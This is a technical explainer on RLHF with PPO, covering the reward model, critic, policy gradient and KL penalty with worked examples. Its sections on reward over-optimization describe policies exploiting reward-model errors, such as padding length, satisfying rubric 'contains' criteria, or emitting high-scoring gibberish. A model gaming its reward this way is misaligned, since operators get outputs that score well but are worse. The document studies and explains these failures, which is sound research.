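# Reward Model, Critic and Policy: Why RLHF with PPO Trains Three Coupled Models Under a KL Penalty

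## The models in the pipeline and which of them learn

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second neural network learns to predict which response they will prefer. The language model is then trained to write responses that the second network scores highly. The best-known version of RLHF does this last step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. OpenAI used this version to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT models.

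Ordinary training teaches a language model to predict the next word of human-written text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not separate serious errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. Another problem is that people can often recognise a good result without being able to produce one. They could grade the model's attempts instead, but reinforcement learning needs far too many attempts for people to grade them all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore fitted a reward function to a modest number of human comparisons and trained the learning system against that function. RLHF for language models still works this way.

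### Writing as a series of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257), the sampling code draws one, and the lengthened text becomes the input to the next step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

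Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this factorization in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to treat a language model as a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. In a video game or robotics task, the environment may also respond unpredictably to an action.

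In their summarization system, Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model that scored only whole summaries, with no reward at intermediate steps. They applied no discount for delay, so the reward at the last token counted in full toward the first. A forty-token summary therefore involved forty decisions but received a single score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, described the same arrangement as a "bandit" problem, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. Both descriptions are accurate, but working out which of the forty decisions earned the score requires the token-by-token one.

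### The order of events

Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate these examples. The result is the *SFT model*.

The team trained the *reward model* next. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. They then trained it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.

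Only then did reinforcement learning start, on some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the *reference model*, stays frozen so that the trainer can measure how far the policy has moved. The last network is the *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come while a response is unfinished. One turn of the loop goes like this:

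1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. These samples are *rollouts*.
2. The reward model gives each complete response one score.
3. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each token of the same responses. The trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward where the policy's probabilities have drifted from these.
4. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every token.
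5. The trainer compares rewards with predictions to get an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better things went than expected. The policy update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, and PPO's clipping rule limits how much an update can gain by moving any one probability.
6. The critic's weights move toward the rewards that came in, and the policy writes a fresh batch.

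PPO usually takes a few gradient steps on each batch before discarding it. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch and sampled two million responses in a run. They used only 5,000 human judgments for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarization. The practical reason for a reward model is that PPO needs scores for far more responses than people have judged.

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both are language models that output a single number. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams started the critic from the reward model's weights, while others start it from the same language model as the policy, as *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes. But the reward model scores a finished text, and the score does not depend on what wrote it. The critic predicts how well a particular policy will score when it continues an unfinished text. For example,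 the correct prediction for "The capital of Australia is" is high if the current policy nearly always continues with "Canberra", but it was low for the same words last week if the policy then tended to continue with "Sydney".

The models can differ in size. Stiennon's team used the same size for the policy, reward model and critic. Ouyang's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with a 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved computation, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic.

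### The policy gradient, and why it is noisy

The loop needs a way to turn "this response scored 1.3" into a change in the policy's weights. Write θ for those weights and r(x, y) for the score. The quantity to maximize is the average score over everything the policy might write:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all responses y

Changing θ changes the probabilities and leaves the scores alone, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y). Nobody can sum over all possible responses. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own samples:

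∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Since π(y | x) is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and so is the gradient of that logarithm. The trainer samples a response, finds the direction in weight space that would make each token more probable, adds these directions together, multiplies the sum by the score and takes a small step. Because the score is only a multiplier, the trainer never has to differentiate through the reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general derivation, which covers environments that respond to actions in their own way.

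The formula is right on average, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between tokens A and B, at 50% each, and has one weight, the log odds of A. The gradient of the log probability is then +0.5 when A is sampled and −0.5 when B is. Let A score 11 and B score 10. A sample of A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The true gradient is the average of the two, 0.25, which is a small push toward A. Each estimate misses it by 5.25, and it takes 441 samples to bring the typical error of their average down to 0.25, the size of the gradient itself.

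Almost all of that noise comes from the scores being around 10 when only their difference of 1 matters. If we subtract 10.5 from both scores, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sample of B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so one draw is enough.

The number 10.5 is a *baseline*. Subtracting it is legitimate because whatever b one subtracts, its contribution to the average gradient is zero, as long as b does not depend on the token drawn. Write s for the state and a for the token:

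E[ b(s) · ∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) · Σ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, work out what information a baseline may use. It may use a reference answer to the prompt, but not the response's later tokens or its reward, since these can depend on the token being evaluated. Within these limits, even a badly trained baseline leaves the gradient correct on average, though it removes less noise or adds some.

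Real responses are harder than the toy case because hundreds of later random choices also affect the score and every token gets the same multiplier. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show that when the total reward is bounded, an upper bound on the variance of the basic estimator grows in proportion to the number of actions. A growing upper bound does not prove that the noise itself grows, so they also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, dividing the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of its average. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that ratio rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200, even with a baseline. They did not make this measurement on language models.

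The simplest baseline is the average score of the batch, which doesn't account for some prompts being easier than others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average over several responses to the same prompt. The critic supplies a separate baseline at every token, so a response that starts well and then goes wrong can get credit for the start and blame for the rest. PPO implementations usually also blend the critic's predictions with observed rewards, using generalized advantage estimation, and the guarantee that a bad baseline won't bias the gradient then no longer holds.

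### KL divergence

The drift penalty in step 3 rests on the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

or in words, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over text that the policy itself has written. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

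Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model says "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after some training the policy says "yes" with probability 0.9. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.588 for "yes" and log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.609 for "no". Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, the divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. The log ratio of a single sample can be negative, as it is for "no", but the divergence cannot. Averaging the log of the inverted ratio over the reference model's answers gives a different value, about 0.511 nats. The log ratios of the tokens in a response add up, so a hundred tokens at 0.05 nats each make 5 nats.

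Ziegler and colleagues put this into the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. This is a penalty rather than a constraint, although they called it a "KL constraint" and the name is still used. The policy can move 50 nats from the reference model if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the divergence toward a chosen value, which is closer to a real constraint. The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model was trained on text much like the SFT model's, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from such text.

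### Three learning problems

The PPO loop uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The reference model never learns, because it is useful only if it stays fixed. The other three each have a different learning problem. The policy has also been trained earlier, through supervised fine-tuning. In the table, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

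| | Reward model | Critic | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Human comparisons of responses to the same prompt | Rollouts from the current policy, at every token | The same rollouts |
| Target | The response that the labeler preferred | The reward still to come, less KL penalties | No answer to copy, only a higher average reward after the KL penalty |
| Loss | −log σ(preferred score − rejected score) | (prediction − remaining reward)² | −advantage × log probability of the token; PPO uses a clipped variant |
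| Does the target move? | Not until people label new comparisons | Yes, whenever the policy changes | The objective holds still while the reward model is frozen; the rollouts and advantages do not |

The reward model has the most ordinary training problem of the three, with a fixed dataset and a right answer for each item. The critic is trained with a squared error against a number that depends on the policy, which has changed by the next batch. The policy's updates in turn depend on the critic's predictions, so each of the two is training on something that the other is changing. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained with one response per prompt and identified this interdependence as their primary source of instability. They updated the critic twice for each policy update so that it could keep up.

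Freezing the reward model is convenient but not necessary, and some teams have kept training it. Christiano's team continued to collect comparisons and refit the reward function while the policy trained. Ziegler's team compared a version that retrained the reward model 19 times during a run with one that never retrained it. Labelers preferred the retrained version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but retraining made no real difference when the task was to continue a text in a given style. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that reward modelling and PPO can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the latest policy's output, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised models.

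### Where the design came from

The method developed over five years. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, using the policy gradient algorithms A2C and TRPO rather than PPO. Human raters compared video clips of one or two seconds, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language, training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO and adding a KL penalty taken from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Their summarizers learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, which labelers liked. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely, used larger models and gave the critic its own network, because a critic sharing weights with the policy could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter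 model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the tasks customers were giving GPT-3, and labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls InstructGPT's three steps canonical.

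The same lecture still lists PPO as an option for preference tuning, alongside direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. But Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO in 2025. Interest in critics has since revived for long tasks. Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

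## The reward model: learning a score from human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Each of their main PPO runs then produced a million new summaries for the reward model to score.

The reward model could also learn to predict grades that people give responses on a scale. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numbers when the differences were fine, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. People also use scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8 even when both would rank the responses in the same order. The drawback of a comparison is that it doesn't show how much better the preferred response is.

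### From choices to scores

The reward model's new final layer, called the *scalar head*, produces its single number. This layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps its weights from earlier training. Stiennon's team found that the random starting weights and the order of the data both affected the result, so they trained three to ten copies and kept the best.

To learn from choices, the model needs a rule connecting scores with choices. RLHF takes this rule from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who proposed it in 1952:

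P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a person will prefer the first response. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the model gives 1.2 to the summary that the labeler chose and 0.4 to the other. It then gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(1.2 − 0.4) ≈ 0.69, so the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, in proportion to one minus the probability of the choice. That factor is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

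The reward model learns how far apart to score two responses from how often people disagree about them. If seven people in ten prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above B. If nine in ten do, the best gap is about 2.2. Most pairs get only one label, so in practice the network has to combine labels from similar pairs.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this repetition made the reward model overfit within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, which also saved computation because each response went through the network only once.

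The Bradley–Terry rule is a simplification, because a single score cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups with opposite tastes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the rule as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

### Why trainers normalize the scores

The loss depends only on differences between scores. If we add the same constant c to every score, then

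σ( (r(x, chosen) + c) − (r(x, rejected) + c) ) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

and the loss does not change. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a proof that scores 1.

Before reinforcement learning, trainers shift the reward model's scores so that a chosen set of responses averages 0. Stiennon's team used human-written reference summaries, and Ouyang's team used their labelers' demonstrations, so in both cases a positive score means roughly "better than what a person wrote". Ziegler's team used the language model's own responses and also scaled the scores to a variance of 1.

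Adding a constant to every score can only add noise to the policy gradient, as with the scores of 10 and 11 in the earlier example. Scaling the scores has a more direct effect, because doubling every score without changing the KL coefficient β halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

### How accurate reward models are

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Stiennon's team trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single person.

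Ouyang's team tested whether a reward model learns only the preferences of the labelers whose comparisons it was trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on comparisons from four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the preferences of the new labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

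A model's accuracy can exceed that last number. Suppose every comparison were equally hard and each labeler picked the more popular response with probability 0.83. Two labelers would then agree 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time, while a model that always picked the more popular response would match 83% of the labels. The same effect appears on a small scale in Stiennon's data, where a majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labelers.

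Reward models also make systematic mistakes, which matter more for training than random ones because a policy can learn to exploit them. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the altered version lower 97.2% of the time. But when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

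*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and harder test with 1,865 prompts. In most of its six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing gets 25%. The best of more than 100 models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". These figures are not comparable with the 72% above because most of the labels are based on checks of correctness instead of one person's preference.

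### Accuracy is not enough

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores for 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They also used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Beyond a modest level of accuracy, the results were all about equally good, except that some high-scoring reward models barely helped. These came from a different line of models than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

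Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that it also matters how widely a reward model spreads its scores across the responses the policy typically writes. Two reward models can both rank every response correctly, yet one might give typical responses scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 while the other gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first model's scores are so close together that the policy gets almost no gradient. Rescaling doesn't help if most of the spread lies among responses that the policy almost never produces.

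Razin's team proved that as the variance of the rewards shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate weight for each possible response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another.

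### Reward over-optimization

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is also a limited test of the reward model because the responses it has to score change as the policy changes. PPO trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Some of these are good, but others score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. In *reward over-optimization*, the wrongly scored responses come to dominate, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

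Stiennon's team demonstrated this by training several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL coefficient, and asking human labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written references. The summaries improved with light optimization, but with more they fell short of the quality the reward model predicted, and eventually the score became anti-correlated with human preference.

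Measuring the effect precisely this way would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

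One of their examples applies best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses sampled | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air" | 0.90 | −0.34 |
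| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search picked the right answer from ten responses but a wrong one from a hundred. The gold model can also be wrong, as in the last row, where it rated the pothole above the sponge.

Single questions are noisy, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's level, was close to

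best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they erode. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The PPO formula was chosen more for convenience. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

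The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1). In the PPO experiments, a was nearly the same for all proxy reward models, while b fell steadily as they grew, so larger reward models had later and higher peaks. As a hypothetical example, let a = 1. With b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7 nats. With b = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at about 20 nats. A somewhat more robust reward model therefore allows much more optimization before quality declines.

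Making the policy larger had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score.

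PPO reached a given gold score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods, although it works well for tracking how far optimization has gone within one method. When Gao's team plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

### Why quality falls

Random errors in the reward model cannot fully explain these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better, and the other point is noise. Selecting for higher scores would raise average quality only half as much as the score, but quality would keep rising.

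Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality shifts as the policy changes. Gao's team thought this shift was the main cause, and gave answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then produces longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps, and the training data contains no comparisons that would correct the reward model.

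*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which reward-model errors do the most damage. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the factor for the top response is about 150 times the factor for the median one. Errors among mediocre responses hardly matter, because the policy soon stops writing them. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the ideal result at moderate divergence. One that ranked the top responses in reverse order gave good results at first, but they then collapsed.

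Zhang and colleagues used *rubrics* instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model checks which of them a response meets. The first rubrics agreed with the reference judge on 66.2% of pairs of weak responses but only 40.3% of pairs of strong ones, counting ties as errors. The researchers then refined the rubrics by asking a language model what distinguished one excellent response from another. Agreement on strong pairs rose to between 48% and 49%, and in long training runs on medical and financial questions the decline began much later.

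Policies can exploit rubrics too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its rubrics rewarded a response for containing something. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share they met of criteria about errors and forbidden content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Policies trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model, also degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

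### How much optimization the data can support

Gao's team found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Both halves of the formula can be explained by assuming that the quality of responses varies like independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and choosing it uses about log n nats of the KL budget K, so the gain grows with the square root of K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this simplified setting the data contain no information about any others. Even with an unlimited KL budget, the gain therefore cannot exceed that from choosing the best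 of 2M responses.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so it remains unknown whether the law holds for PPO.

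If it does, human data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The KL budget should also grow slowly, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data.

### What the KL penalty did in these experiments

Penalizing divergence is the standard defence against over-optimization, but the results of Gao et al. suggest that it is a rather crude one. They ran most of their PPO experiments without a penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping training early would. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. They warned that this result could be particularly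 sensitive to the training settings.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward itself. New comparisons of the policy's own responses can correct some of the reward's errors. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization decreased over successive rounds of retraining the reward model, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

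## The KL penalty: what staying near the reference model does to the objective

The KL penalty leaves the reward model's mistakes in place, but it changes which policy the training aims for. Without it, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response. With it, the policy has to gain enough score to pay for each departure from the reference model. For a single prompt, the goal is to find the policy π that maximizes

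J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL penalty subtracts β points from the score for each nat the policy moves away from the reference model. At β = 0.05, moving one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the score by more than 0.05 points.

### The exact optimum

A simple formula gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the score:

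r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Substituting this into J makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So J is largest at π*. (DPO starts from the same expression for the score.)

Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check how close PPO comes to the optimum. To estimate the optimal reward, they sampled many continuations from a 124-million-parameter reference model and reweighted them by exp(score/β). After two million training samples, PPO fell well short of the optimal reward at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The check works only at modest divergences, because at larger ones the optimum depends on responses that almost never appear in a sample.

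The formula is easier to interpret as a statement about odds. For two responses to the same prompt,

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β )

In the earlier case, seven people in ten prefer A and the scores differ by 0.85. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes A seven times for every three times it writes B. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the exponent is 20 times larger and the odds are about 23 million to one, so the policy almost always writes A even though only a modest majority of labelers prefer it.

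### Three responses, one of them overrated

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives the new probabilities: 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

The last column of the table covers the case where the score of 3 is a mistake and the third response is really worth 0, the same as the first.

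| β | Response 1 (score 0) | Response 2 (score 1) | Response 3 (score 3) | KL in nats | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 2.74 | 0.08 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

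The table shows over-optimization on a small scale. At β = 2, true quality is higher than it was before training because probability has moved from the first response to the second. As β falls further, the overrated response takes probability from both of the others. The average score keeps rising as β falls, so someone who saw only the score would pick the smallest β. True quality peaks near β = 1.5, but finding that point requires an independent measure of quality.

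A larger β limits how much the mistaken score can change the policy, but it would limit the effect of a correct score equally, because the formula multiplies the third response's probability by exp(3/β) whether or not the score of 3 is right. If the score were right, β = 2 would be a poor choice, since the policy would write the best response only 17% of the time.

Training can also make the policy worse despite the penalty. If the third response were harmful, with a true quality of −2, the reference model's average true quality would be 0.15, and the optimal policy's would be lower at every β. It would drop only slightly at β = 5, to 0.11, but at β = 1 it would fall to −0.56.

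### Why the original papers used a penalty

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model saw in training, and it keeps the policy exploring instead of settling on a single kind of response. Ziegler and colleagues gave both reasons and a third for their style tasks. They asked labelers to judge only style, such as how positive a continuation was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

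In one experiment, they also trained a policy without the penalty. The reward came from a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to recognize positive sentiment, and the policy had to continue passages from novels. It gave the same continuation for all three passages in their published samples: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, according to the classifier, that the text was positive.

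The team then tried rewarding variety directly, with a bonus for *entropy*. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how widely it spreads its probability over different responses. The samples now differed a little from one another, but they were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly") and scored just as high. Splitting the KL divergence into two parts helps to explain this result:

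KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

The first part rewards variety, as the entropy bonus did. The second penalizes the policy for writing text to which the reference model assigns low probability, which an entropy bonus does not do.

The KL penalty for gibberish can be very large. If the reference model gave each of 24 tokens a probability of 1 in 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the whole string would have a log probability of about −260. At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote this string would incur a penalty of 26 points, far more than the classifier's reward of 8. If the policy instead always wrote a fluent continuation that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, the penalty would be only 1.4 points. The penalty therefore discourages nonsense much more strongly than unusual but readable text.

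### The penalty as a Bayesian prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offer another way to understand the objective in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then rescales the result to sum to 1. The formula for π* has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior, exp(score/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Since J(π) equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), training the policy amounts to fitting it to this posterior as closely as possible, which statisticians call *variational inference*.

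In the three-response example, subtracting 3 from every score leaves the optimum unchanged, and at β = 1 the exponentials become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. We can treat these as the probabilities that each response is acceptable. If we sample from the reference model and keep each response with its probability of being acceptable, the kept responses are split 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, as in the table. This filter discards 88% of the samples, whereas a trained policy would generate responses in these proportions directly.

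At β = 0 the prior drops out, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and stress that neither a better reward model nor better exploration would prevent it, because it is the correct solution to the unpenalized problem. They concede that there is a case for wanting only one best answer in translation or summarization, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain a model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

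They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their main evidence is a method that fits a similar target without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. This shows that reinforcement learning is not the only way to reach such a target, but it doesn't settle which description of RLHF is better, since both lead to the same π*. The Bayesian reading also treats the reward model's scores as reliable evidence. In the example, the posterior gives the third response the same probability whether or not its score is a mistake.

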